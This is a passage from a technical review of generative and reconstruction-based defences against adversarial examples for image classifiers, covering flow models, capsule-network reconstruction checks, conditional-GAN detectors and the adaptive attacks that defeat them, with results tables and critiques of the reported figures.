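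The argument for generative classifiers is that an attacker has to make the image itself resemble the wrong class. With a feature extractor φ in front of the generative model, only the features φ(x) have to resemble that class. If two images have the same features, the deep Bayes model gives them the same likelihood under every label, and no detector that uses those likelihoods, or the label probabilities computed from them, can separate the images. The system can therefore be no more robust than φ, which comes from a network trained as an ordinary classifier.

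A small extractor for the four-pixel images illustrates this. Let D again be the third pixel minus the fourth, which is zero in every clean image, and let φ return two numbers: the mean of the left-hand pixels minus 10D, and the mean of the right-hand pixels plus 10D. The clean A image (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1) has the features (1, 0.1). Raising the third pixel by 0.05 and lowering the fourth by 0.05 changes the features to (0, 1.1). The class B image (0, 0, 1.1, 1.1) has the same features, so even a perfect generative model of B's features would accept the altered image as a B. The change has an L2 length of only 0.07, and the altered image's squared pixel distance to the nearest B image is still about 2.

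### How little the label counts in training

Pixel-based deep Bayes failed on photographs before anyone attacked it, since it could not classify them well. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, traced this to the training objective. A conditional generative model usually learns by maximum likelihood, which minimises the average of −log p(x, y). This splits into two parts:

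−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

With logarithms to base 2, each part is the length in bits of the shortest message that would describe the image or the label using the model. For ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the image and gives every label a probability of 10% needs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for the label. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If each value takes an illustrative 3 bits, the image takes 9,216 bits. Knowing the label would shorten the image's description by at most 3.32 bits, or 0.036%.

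Describing textures slightly better, by 0.01 bits per colour value, could reduce a model's loss by more than nine times as much as getting the labels right. Confident mistakes also add heavily to the loss, because −log p(y|x) has no upper limit, so a model that is unsure about the class does better to treat the labels as nearly equally likely. Getting the labels right as well would still increase the likelihood, but the gain is tiny compared with that from everything else the model has to learn.

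*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) had already reported this for PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Giving the model the ImageNet class, one of a thousand, made little difference to the likelihood, although the generated pictures looked much better. At 32 × 32 pixels, that label carries about 0.003 bits per colour value. A later version, *PixelCNN++* (2017), reached 2.94 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10 with labels, but the labels made overfitting harder to avoid.

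Fetaya and colleagues measured the effect with flow models. Every step of a flow network is reversible, so it turns an image into a latent vector without losing information, and the exact likelihood is easy to compute. Each class has its own normal distribution in the latent space. Flows have no encoder to fool and use no sampling, so neither can explain a failure. Fetaya and colleagues compared plain maximum likelihood with a reweighted version and a split version. The reweighted version divides the image term by the number of values in the image, which makes the label term count 3,072 times as much on CIFAR-10. The split version also reserves a few latent dimensions for the label. They repeated the comparison of the plain and reweighted versions with PixelCNN++.

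| Dataset and model | Training | Clean accuracy | Bits per value (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, flow | Plain | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| MNIST, flow | Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| MNIST, flow | Split | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, flow | Plain | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, flow | Reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| CIFAR-10, flow | Split | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ | Plain | 25.5% | 3.05 |
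| CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ | Reweighted | 85.8% | 3.34 |

With plain training, PixelCNN++ modelled the photographs better than the flow did but labelled only a quarter of them correctly. Reweighting raised accuracy a lot but made the likelihood worse. For the flow, it worsened by 0.07 bits per value, roughly 65 times the most that knowing the label could improve it.

### Why a wrong label doesn't look unusual

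The label's small effect on the likelihood also undermines logit detection, even when the classifier is accurate. To be 99.999% sure of one label among ten, a model needs to give it a log-likelihood about 14 higher than the others in natural logarithms, or about 20 bits. (Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as about 6, which is the value in base 10.) Clean images differ from each other by far more than 20 bits. The reweighted flow averaged 3.54 bits per value on CIFAR-10, but more than a fifth of the test images needed over 4. Those images took at least 1,400 bits more than the average, so 20 extra bits for a wrong label would go unnoticed. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the likelihoods of test images under the right label and under the most likely wrong one.

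Classification doesn't have this problem, because it compares one image's scores under ten labels, and whatever makes the image easy or hard to describe cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the likelihood is compared with a fixed threshold. The defender could use the difference between the labels' scores instead, but that difference is the classifier's confidence, which attackers manipulate. Similarly, a reconstruction check can work only if changing the label alters the reconstruction distance by more than that distance varies among clean images.

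### A nearly perfect model can still fail

Fetaya and colleagues proved that a better generative model need not solve the problem. They constructed a case in which the model is almost exactly right and an attacker can still fool it on nearly half of all inputs without being detected.

Their example uses points in a space with many dimensions. The numbers here are chosen to match the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.01:

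1. Nearly all the points of class 0 (99.9%) lie in a thin shell between 1 and 1.01 from the origin. The other 0.1% lie in the ball inside it.
2. One in a million points of class 1 also lies in the inner ball. The rest are far away, between 2 and 3 from the origin.
3. The model is exactly right about class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the shell and the inner ball.

In 3,072 dimensions, the thin shell has about 19 trillion times the volume of the ball inside it. A model that spreads probability evenly over both therefore puts almost all of it in the shell, where nearly all of class 0 lies. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and the true distribution is at most 0.031 in one direction and 0.001 in the other.

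In the inner ball, however, the model is badly wrong. A point there is really a thousand times more likely to belong to class 0 than to class 1, but under the model class 1 is about 19 million times more likely. An attacker can get a confident wrong label by moving almost any class 0 point inwards by about 0.01. The model also gives the new point a much higher likelihood than the old one, so a detector that rejects unlikely inputs accepts it.

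The proof shows that a small average error can't guarantee robustness, because an attacker can move inputs into a region that clean data almost never reaches. It doesn't show that photographs are arranged this way, and stronger assumptions about the data or the model might still allow a guarantee.

### Attacks on flow models

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the reweighted and split flows, each protected by a detector that rejected any image that needed more than a set number of bits per value to encode. The detector accepted every clean MNIST test image but only 78.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

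The adaptive version of the Boundary Attack treats rejection as an eleventh class and starts from a real image of the target class, which the detector accepts. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a wrong label and escaped detection, as a range over the two flows.

| Attack | MNIST, L2 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, detector-unaware | 0–1% | 0% |
| Boundary, detector-unaware | 36–43% | 67–72% |
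| Carlini-Wagner, adaptive | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary, adaptive | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive Boundary Attack beat both flows completely, though they would have looked very robust if tested only with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues had not tried the Boundary Attack on deep Bayes.

The table only partly supports Fetaya and colleagues' description of their MNIST models as robust. The detector-unaware Boundary Attack got past the reweighted flow 43% of the time, and an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so robust accuracy was at most 57%. This is well below the 80% that Schott and colleagues measured for ABS at the same budget. The adaptive version of the attack succeeded less often than the unaware one because it could not pass through images that the detector would reject.

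### Images between two classes

The Boundary Attack's path runs roughly along the line between two images, so Fetaya and colleagues tested the flows on images along such lines. They blended pairs of real images x₀ and x₁ from different classes as αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀, with α going from 0 to 1. The halfway image is a double exposure that belongs to neither class.

On MNIST, the flow's likelihood dropped between the two digits, as it should, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs they were made from. The detector accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, although it rejected a fifth of ordinary test images. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without passing through an unlikely image.

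This is probably because blending two photographs softens their fine detail, which takes many bits to describe. Fetaya and colleagues made test images by placing MNIST digits on greyscale CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The flow needed 4.58 bits per value when the backgrounds were sharp but only 1.67 when they were strongly blurred, which supports this explanation.

These images were made mainly to find out why MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave such different results. The digits were as easy to classify as before, and the flow reached 98% accuracy with sharp backgrounds. But the blends were at least as likely as real images, as on CIFAR-10. The problem therefore comes from the amount of detail unrelated to the class, not from difficulty in telling the classes apart. Given that an MNIST image shows a 7, a model can predict most of the pixels, but a photograph of a cat can have many different poses, lighting conditions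 and backgrounds.

### Attempts to fix the problem

Fetaya and colleagues tried several remedies. Replacing the normal distributions in the latent space with ones that tolerate outliers made no significant difference, and they had little success with softening the training labels to penalise confident mistakes less. They also added a GAN's training objective, which should have penalised the model for giving real images a low probability under their own class, but the combination was too unstable to train well.

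*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, 2020) changed the objective to the information bottleneck, which rewards a model for keeping what predicts the label and discarding the rest. A flow normally can't discard anything, so the method introduces a small, controlled loss of information. Ardizzone reports that models between the purely generative and purely discriminative extremes give uncertainty estimates that compare well with those of both. Such estimates would help a system recognise doubtful inputs, but they don't show how the models handle deliberate attacks.

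Better generators have since weakened one part of Fetaya and colleagues' case by showing that good likelihood and good accuracy are compatible. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) used score-based models, which are closely related to diffusion models, and reached the best accuracy of any generative classifier on CIFAR-10 at the time, with competitive likelihoods. However, the models were still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and they were at most slightly more robust than standard classifiers on images with ordinary corruptions. Later generative classifiers use newer kinds of generator, as in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025).

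Another option, which is part of ContraNet's design, is to keep the conditional generator but train it so that its output has to depend on the label. Training a conditional VAE only to reconstruct its input does little to make it use the label, because the latent vector can carry everything the decoder needs. If the decoder doesn't use the label, a reconstruction check would accept a wrong one.

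## Reconstruction from the winning class: capsule networks

A reconstruction can be made to depend on the label by building it from the values the classifier uses to choose that label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, tried an early version of this by attaching a decoder to an MNIST digit classifier. The decoder had a narrow layer of ten neurons, which also received the classifier's ten logits (its raw scores). When an attack had distorted the logits, the reconstruction looked wrong. The detector measured the mean difference between the input and its reconstruction. When an adversarial image was compared with a clean one, this difference was larger for the adversarial image 96.2% of the time.

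Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report an attack aimed at the decoder, and they conceded that future attacks might bypass all their detectors. Wiyatno and colleagues note that later attacks have done so.

### What a capsule is

A neuron in an ordinary network outputs one number. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector. The vector's length indicates how likely it is that something is present in the image, and its direction describes that thing's attributes, such as its pose. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton built a classifier out of capsules in 2017, with one final capsule for each class. The class with the longest vector wins. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, set out the steps for 28 × 28 greyscale images:

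1. Convolutional layers turn the image into 1,152 primary capsules of eight numbers each.
2. Each primary capsule uᵢ casts a vote for every class j by multiplying its vector by a learned matrix, Wᵢⱼuᵢ.
3. A procedure called routing adds up the votes for each class as a weighted sum and squashes the length of the result to below 1. It then gives more weight to the votes that agree with that result, and repeats.
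4. The output is ten vectors, one per class, of 16 numbers each.

The network also has a decoder that produces an image from these 160 numbers. Before decoding, the network masks the nine losing capsules by setting their 144 numbers to zero. The position of the remaining 16 numbers encodes the label, and their values act as the latent vector. During training, the network keeps the capsule of the correct class instead of the winning capsule.

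Sabour and colleagues had added the decoder to improve classification. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned it into a reconstruction check, which rejects x if

‖r(v) − x‖₂ > θ

where v is the winning capsule's vector and r is the decoder. They set θ at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images, for a false-positive rate of 5%. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, kept the same check and tested it much more thoroughly.

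The check needs only one reconstruction and no search, so it takes far less computation than ABS. But the same layers produce the label and the latent vector, so an attacker can manipulate both with one perturbation.

### Two ordinary networks for comparison

Both papers also compare the capsule network with two ordinary convolutional networks with decoders, to find out how much the label and the capsules each contribute. The convolutional networks have as many parameters as the capsule network and similar accuracy on clean images.

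- The masked network divides its last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class. The sum of each group is that class's score, and the decoder receives only the winning group, with zeros for the rest.
- The unmasked network passes the whole layer to the decoder, whichever class wins.

Masking should make an over-flexible generator depend on the label, as the four-pixel example shows. Suppose that the last layer holds one number per class, the mean brightness of the left-hand pixels for A and of the right-hand pixels for B. For the clean image (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1), these means are 1 and 0.1. A decoder that receives both can output (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) whatever the label, at a squared distance of 0.02 from the image. With masking, the decoder receives only the 1 under label A and only the 0.1 under label B, and the squared distances are 0.04 for A and 2.02 for B.

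### Attacks that ignore the check

Qin and colleagues' standard "white-box" attacks are detector-unaware because they use the network's gradients but not the reconstruction distance. The table gives the undetected rate, the share of attacked images that get a wrong label and pass the check. Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, is 100% minus this rate. All the attacks in the table are untargeted, and the budgets are L-infinity limits for projected gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

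| Dataset | Attack | Capsule network | Masked network | Unmasked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 19% | 28% | 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, 0.1 | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| SVHN | PGD, 0.1 | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 94% | 90% | 95% |

The check works well on MNIST but poorly on house numbers, even against attackers who don't know about it. Qin and colleagues blame the L2 distance, which measures visual similarity less well for colour photographs.

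Masking usually helped, most clearly against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. But under targeted projected gradient descent, the masked network did worse than the unmasked one on Fashion-MNIST (28% undetected versus 19%) and slightly worse on SVHN (90% versus 86%).

The check also caught most errors from ordinary damage to MNIST images. The capsule network mislabelled 92% of images after a change of contrast, but flagged all of these errors. The masked network mislabelled 72% of the same images, and its unflagged errors made up 32.6% of all the images. The unmasked network's unflagged errors made up 49.4%.

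### The reconstructive attack

An adaptive attacker wants a wrong label with a small reconstruction distance, the aim called matching in the discussion of attacks on generators. Frosst and colleagues first tried this by adding the distance to a standard attack's objective. Qin and colleagues split each iteration of their reconstructive attack into two updates:

δ ← clip( δ + cβ · sign ∇ ℓ(f(x + δ), y) )

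δ ← clip( δ − c(1 − β) · sign ∇ ‖r(v) − (x + δ)‖₂ )

The first update raises the classifier's loss ℓ for the true label y. The second brings the reconstruction under the new label closer to the altered image. The constant c is the step size, β sets the balance between the two updates, and clip keeps the perturbation within the budget. In the targeted version, the first update raises the score of the target class instead. Qin and colleagues tuned β for each network and dataset. They also tried a single weighted objective for targeted attacks, but it was weaker.

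The next table gives the success rate followed by the undetected rate, for the same budgets as before. The success rate is the share of images that get the wrong label the attacker wanted, whether or not the check rejects them.

| Dataset | Aim | Capsule network | Masked network | Unmasked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Targeted | 50.7% / 33.7% | 98.6% / 68.1% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| MNIST | Untargeted | 88.1% / 37.9% | 99.4% / 87.7% | 95.1% / 70.5% |
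| Fashion-MNIST | Targeted | 53.7% / 29.8% | 78.1% / 72.0% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Untargeted | 84.9% / 75.5% | 91.5% / 86.0% | 98.9% / 90.0% |
| SVHN | Targeted | 82.0% / 79.2% | 99.0% / 97.9% | 99.5% / 99.3% |
| SVHN | Untargeted | 98.9% / 97.5% | 99.9% / 99.5% | 100.0% / 99.9% |

Qin and colleagues' main table gives 89.8% and 84.4% for the masked network under targeted attack on Fashion-MNIST. Their full results list those two numbers under a different attack, so the main table probably contains a copying error. The table above uses the figures from the full results.

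On SVHN, the check is close to useless against this attack. The capsule network mislabelled 98.9% of the attacked images, and the mislabelled images that the check caught made up only 1.4% of all those attacked, although it rejects about 5% of clean images. Qin and colleagues conclude that their attack fools the detector but has a much lower success rate. This holds for targeted attacks on MNIST, where the success rate against the capsule network fell from 86% to 50.7%, but on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN it fell by only about two points or less.

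The label also seems to help only modestly here. Masking lowered the undetected rate in five of the six comparisons, by 0.4 to 16.4 points, and raised it by 17 points in the sixth. The capsule network's lead over the masked network is generally larger than the effect of masking, and masking can't explain that lead because both networks use it.

Qin and colleagues also tested a capsule network with a deeper decoder on CIFAR-10, where it labelled 92.2% of clean images correctly. They published the detection results only as curves. At a budget of 8/255, masking, which sets the losing capsules to zero, let fewer reconstructive attacks through than giving the decoder every capsule. It also did slightly better than giving the decoder the winning vector without the zeros that mark its position and so reveal the class.

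### The images that pass

Frosst and colleagues noticed that many of the SVHN images their attack had pushed towards 0 looked like zeros. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks aimed at the trousers class produced trouser-like pictures only with the capsule network, and no shoe became trousers. But these images came from 100 steps of 0.01 each. If the limit on each pixel's total change was the one given in the paper for the standard attack (the step size times the number of steps), a pixel could go from black to white.

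Qin and colleagues found the same when they limited the size of the perturbation. They showed randomly chosen SVHN attack images that had passed the check at a budget of 25/255. Many of those made against the capsule network resembled the target digit, which rarely happened with the ordinary networks. On Fashion-MNIST at the same budget, attacks on the capsule network succeeded far more often between classes that look alike, such as a shirt and a T-shirt. This pattern was much weaker in the ordinary networks. In 2019, all of this rested on the researchers' own impression of the pictures.

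### Deflecting attacks

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, made this resemblance the goal. They call an attack "deflected" if it can only get past the defence by making the image look like the target class. Their capsule network has 25 final capsules, ten for the classes and 15 for the background. The decoder receives the winning class capsule and all the background capsules. This should help with photographs, because the class capsule doesn't have to account for the whole picture by itself. But it also gives the decoder information about the image that doesn't pass through the class capsule. On CIFAR-10, the winning capsule supplies 8 numbers, and the background capsules supply another 120 whichever class wins.

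A new training loss works against this. It feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier and penalises the network if the label changes. The system then applies three detectors and rejects the input if any of them objects:

- The global threshold detector is the original check on reconstruction distance.
- The local best detector reconstructs the input under every label and rejects it if the winning label's reconstruction isn't the closest. This is the comparison a generative classifier makes, used here to audit an ordinary one.
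- The cycle-consistency detector classifies the reconstruction and rejects the input if the label differs from the original one. A network trained without the new loss fails this test on 33.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

The adaptive attack, CC-PGD, again alternates two updates. The second one now minimises

α₁ · d(winner) − α₂ · (mean of d over the losing classes) + α₃ · ℓ(f(r(v)), f(x′))

where d is the distance from the altered image x′ to its reconstruction under a given label. Each term targets one detector. Qin and colleagues settled on weights of 1, 0 and 20, so the final attack makes no direct attempt to fool the local best detector. Raising α₂ had made the attack worse, which they suspect is because the shared background capsules make the first two terms conflict. But the attacker only needs the winning reconstruction to be the closest, and pushing up the average of the others is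 a wasteful way to get there. A term that becomes zero once the detector is satisfied, like the one in Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, might have worked better.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, 28.9% of CC-PGD attacks went undetected. Two other detectors, one that tests how the classifier's scores respond to random noise and one that is a trained classifier, let through 97.8% and 98.4% of adaptive attacks. Both figures come from *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019), which bypassed the noise test with adversarial images whose scores resemble those of clean ones.

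Much of the gap between 28.9% and 98% comes from the classifier. CC-PGD made the capsule network output the target class for only 46.8% of images, so more than half the attacks failed before any detector was involved. The three detectors together caught about 38% of the successful ones. Even ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded only 49.3% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a network without adversarial training. The Carlini-Wagner attack, with no fixed limit on the perturbation, reached 78.0%. As with Defense-GAN, this suggests the attack missed adversarial examples that existed. Qin and colleagues checked that success levelled off by about 200 steps and reached 100% at budgets above 50/255. Those checks rule out a badly broken attack, but not a moderately weak one.

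### The human study

To test whether attacks were really being deflected, Qin and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw one SVHN image at a time and named the digit nearest the centre, with no time limit and no explanation of the study's purpose. There were 1,500 images, each labelled by five people. They came from five sets:

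- clean test images
- successful, undetected attacks on the capsule network, computed on the network itself
- successful, undetected attacks on the capsule network, transferred from a substitute network
- successful attacks on an ordinary network, computed on the network itself
- successful attacks on an ordinary network, transferred from a substitute.

The attack budget was 16/255 throughout. People unanimously read 69.7% of the transferred attacks that got past the capsule network as the target digit, compared with 14.3% for transferred attacks on the ordinary network.

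The difference is large, but the 69.7% figure covers a small, filtered group of images. Only 37.0% of transferred CC-PGD attacks produced the target label, and the detectors then removed some of those. A transferred perturbation that is poorly fitted to the capsule network may succeed and escape detection mainly when it happens to make the image look like the target digit. The images from the ordinary network were not filtered this way. Attacks computed directly on the capsule network, which an attacker with full knowledge would use, resembled the target less often.

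Qin and colleagues did no human study for CIFAR-10. They chose one convincing deflected image per class, at a budget of 25/255, about three times that of their detection tests. They acknowledge that attacks on this dataset do not reliably resemble the target class.

### Is a deflected image still adversarial?

If a person also reads the altered 3 as an 8, the image is not an adversarial example by the usual definition, which requires the network's label to be wrong. The network's "8" is a reasonable answer, so an undetected rate that includes such images counts some correct answers as failures. The ContraNet paper also relies on this argument.

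A deflected image can still do damage. If someone alters a photograph of house number 3 until it shows an 8, a system that reads the photograph will send the parcel to the wrong door. The defence makes the attack visible, since anyone who looks at the photograph will also see an 8, but this is of little use unless people review the images.

The defence also earns this credit only for images that people read as the target class, which a small reconstruction distance doesn't guarantee. In the four-pixel example, an attacker passed the check as B by dimming the image until it looked like neither class, and the defence should have rejected that image. Suppose that 30% of attacked images pass undetected. If people read 70% of those as the target class, the defence fails on 9% of attacked images, but if they read only 14% that way, it fails on about 26%. Any such correction has to be measured separately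 for each dataset and attack. For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues' description of the images gives no grounds for reducing the 28.9%.

### Adversarial patches

Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, tested the check against a different kind of attack, the adversarial patch. This is a visible pattern, such as a sticker, that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene. The attacker can change the pixels under the patch by any amount but can't change the rest. Deng and colleagues optimised each patch over many images, positions and rotations, always with class 0 as the target. For the adaptive version of the attack, they added the reconstruction distance to the objective and tried 14 weights for it.

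They tested a convolutional network with masking, a later type of capsule network whose capsules output matrices, and their own improved version of that capsule network. For the best adaptive attack on each, the table gives the share of patched images that fooled the classifier, then the share that both fooled it and escaped detection.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Capsule network | Improved capsule network |
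|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% / 0.2% | 2.5% / 0.6% | 1.7% / 0.6% |
| SVHN | 3.5% / 2.6% | 12.2% / 10.6% | 14.2% / 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9% / 35.6% | 56.8% / 47.2% | 36.5% / 29.4% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the detector remains partly effective against adaptive patches, but on CIFAR-10 about four in five of the patches that fooled a classifier also escaped detection. The figures for MNIST and SVHN are low mostly because patches failed to fool the classifier. These patches covered 40% of the image, because smaller ones didn't work. A patch that size could show a large 0, which ought to fool a digit classifier more than 3% of the time, so the attack was probably weak.

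### The vote attack

Gu and colleagues suspected that the capsule network's advantage came from routing, which obfuscates the gradients. Their vote attack skips routing, takes the unweighted average of the votes for each class, squashes it, and runs projected gradient descent on the result. The full network, including routing, then classifies the attacked image.

They first tried the vote attack on capsule networks without a detector. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031, accuracy was 17.3% under the ordinary attack and 4.8% under the vote attack. On SVHN, with perturbations of up to 0.047, the figures were 34.8% and 8.1%. An ordinary network had almost no accuracy left in either test.

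They then combined the vote attack with the reconstructive attack against Qin and colleagues' original check on Fashion-MNIST. The undetected rate for the capsule network rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. In the same tests, the rate was 81.2% for the masked network and 92.1% for the unmasked one. The capsule network therefore no longer outperformed an ordinary network with masking, but masking still lowered the undetected rate by about 11 points.

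Gu and colleagues did not test the vote attack on the 2020 three-detector system. The attack might gain little there, because that network runs only one round of routing. If that round weights all votes equally, as a first round usually does, there is hardly any routing to leave out. The system's unusually low attack success rates would then need another explanation.

None of these papers tested spoiling, in which the attacker makes the check reject an image that has the right label. Spoiling works against related systems that使用 an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect AI-generated images. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) increased that error with imperceptible changes to fake images, so that the detectors classified them as real. The altered images also fooled detectors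 they had not been designed for.

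## Searching a conditional GAN for the closest image of a class

A capsule network gets the latent vector from the same layers that choose the label, so one perturbation can corrupt both. Searching a conditional GAN's latent space avoids this, because the result depends only on the input, the label and the generator. Two systems from 2022 use such a search. One searches for the closest image of the class that a classifier predicted, while the other searches every class without using a classifier.

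### A GAN that also classifies

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, built their detector on an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator makes an image G(z, y) from a latent vector and a label. Its discriminator has two outputs: D(x), the probability that x is a real training image, and p_D(y|x), the probability that x belongs to class y. Training uses two quantities:

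L_source = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, y)))]

L_class = E[log p_D(y|x)] + E[log p_D(y|G(z, y))]

In each line, the first average is over real images and the second over generated ones. The discriminator learns to maximise L_source + L_class, that is, to separate real images from generated ones and label both correctly. The generator learns to minimise L_source − L_class, that is, to make images that pass as real and that the discriminator assigns to the intended class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a side effect, AC-GANs tend to generate only images that are easy to classify, sometimes with little variety within a class.

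When the classifier gives an input x the label y, the detector can use three statistics:

- D(x) is low if the image looks unlike the training data.
- p_D(y|x) is low if the discriminator disagrees with the classifier's label.
- The reconstruction distance, min over z of ‖x − G(z, y)‖², is high if the generator can't draw anything close to x under that label. Finding it takes about 300 steps of gradient descent on MNIST.

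The generator version checks only the reconstruction distance. The discriminator version rejects x if log D(x) + log p_D(y|x) is too low, which treats the two probabilities as independent. A combined version fits a normal distribution to all three statistics and rejects improbable combinations. None of the three versions needs attack examples, because the GAN trains on clean images and the defender sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate.

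### The discriminator does the work

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs. The attacks aimed for a random wrong class and did not take the detectors into account. The fast gradient sign method had an L-infinity budget of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on photographs. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no fixed budget, and its high-confidence form had to make the classifier assign the target class a probability above 90%. The tests excluded failed attacks and clean images that the classifier mislabelled.

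The paper reports the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, up to a false-positive rate of 20%. The table shows this area divided by 0.2, which is the average detection rate over that range. Rejecting images at random would score 10%. The detectors used for comparison are f-AnoGAN, an earlier method that uses a GAN without labels, and ADA, which models the features in several of the classifier's layers.

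| Detector | MNIST: Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | MNIST: fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10: Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | CIFAR-10: fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 76% | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Discriminator | 96% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Combined | 96% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| f-AnoGAN | 49% | 44% | 29% | 28% |
| ADA | 86% | 91% | 80% | 89% |

On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction check was no better than chance. The generator reproduced even clean photographs poorly, so a wrong label added little to distances that were already large. Including the reconstruction distance in the combined version made detection worse on this dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested only the discriminator version, which scored 75% to 79%.

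The discriminator's success is weak evidence for analysis by synthesis, because this version never generates an image for comparison. p_D(y|x) is the output of a second classifier, so a low value may mean only that an attack on the first classifier didn't transfer to the second. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement over earlier GAN detectors to conditioning on the class, but on CIFAR-10 the class-conditional generator did worse than f-AnoGAN, which doesn't use labels.

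The search is also slow. On a fast graphics card, it took 3.0 seconds per image on MNIST and 12.9 seconds on CIFAR-10, while the discriminator needed 0.002 seconds or less.

### Correcting labels and using inner layers

When the system rejects an image, it can replace the classifier's label with whichever other class has the highest discriminator probability, p_D(y|x). For Carlini-Wagner attacks that the discriminator version had detected, this gave the right label for 88% to 90% of MNIST images and 83% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images. Using Defense-GAN's reconstructions instead, also with the suspect label excluded, gave the right label for 93% of MNIST images but only 33% to 38% of CIFAR-10 images.

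Wang and colleagues also trained an AC-GAN on the output of the classifier's first convolutional layer instead of on images. Its discriminator detected attacks slightly less well than one trained on images. To look at deeper layers, they plotted the features of cat photographs that an attack had caused the classifier to label as dogs. In the first layer, these features still lay among those of clean cats. By the eleventh convolutional layer they lay between those of cats and dogs, and in the last hidden layer some were very close to those of clean dogs. This fits the result for the deep Bayes classifier, where an attacker could match the features of another class without making the image resemble that class.

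### An informed attack on the discriminator

Wang and colleagues attacked the discriminator version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full knowledge of the defence. They used projected gradient descent on the Carlini-Wagner term plus a weighted detector term, and chose the weight that got the most images past both networks. The detector's false-positive rate was 14%, which is high for practical use.

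With no limit on the perturbation, every image fooled the classifier and escaped detection. With a limit, doing both took larger changes and more steps than fooling the classifier alone. The printed objective adds D(x) and p_D(t|x) for the target class t, so minimising it would make detection more likely. This is probably a printing error, since the attack eventually succeeded on every image. No adaptive attack targeted the generator search, so even the search's MNIST results apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

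### Classification by inversion

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, removed the separate classifier. Their system is a generative classifier like ABS, but one conditional GAN replaces the ten VAEs. They trained it with the Wasserstein method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. For each class c, the system looks for the latent vector that minimises

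L(z, c) = ‖G(z, c) − x‖₂ − β · log P(z)

The first term is the distance from the input to the generated image. P(z) is the normal distribution from which training draws latent vectors, and log P(z) is averaged over the d coordinates of z. With β = 0.5, the second term equals ‖z‖²/(4d) plus a constant, so it penalises unusual latent vectors much as ABS does. The system then works as follows:

1. Pick a class and draw a random latent vector.
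2. Take 200 gradient steps to reduce L.
3. Repeat from ten random starting points and keep the lowest value of L.
4. Do the same for every class and output the class with the lowest value.

With ten classes, this takes 20,000 gradient steps per image, ten times as many as Defense-GAN with the same settings. With a thousand classes, it would take 2 million. Alirezaei and Tasdizen describe the amount of computation as a drawback but give no timings. At the speed of Wang and colleagues' search, trying all ten CIFAR-10 classes one after another would take more than two minutes per image.

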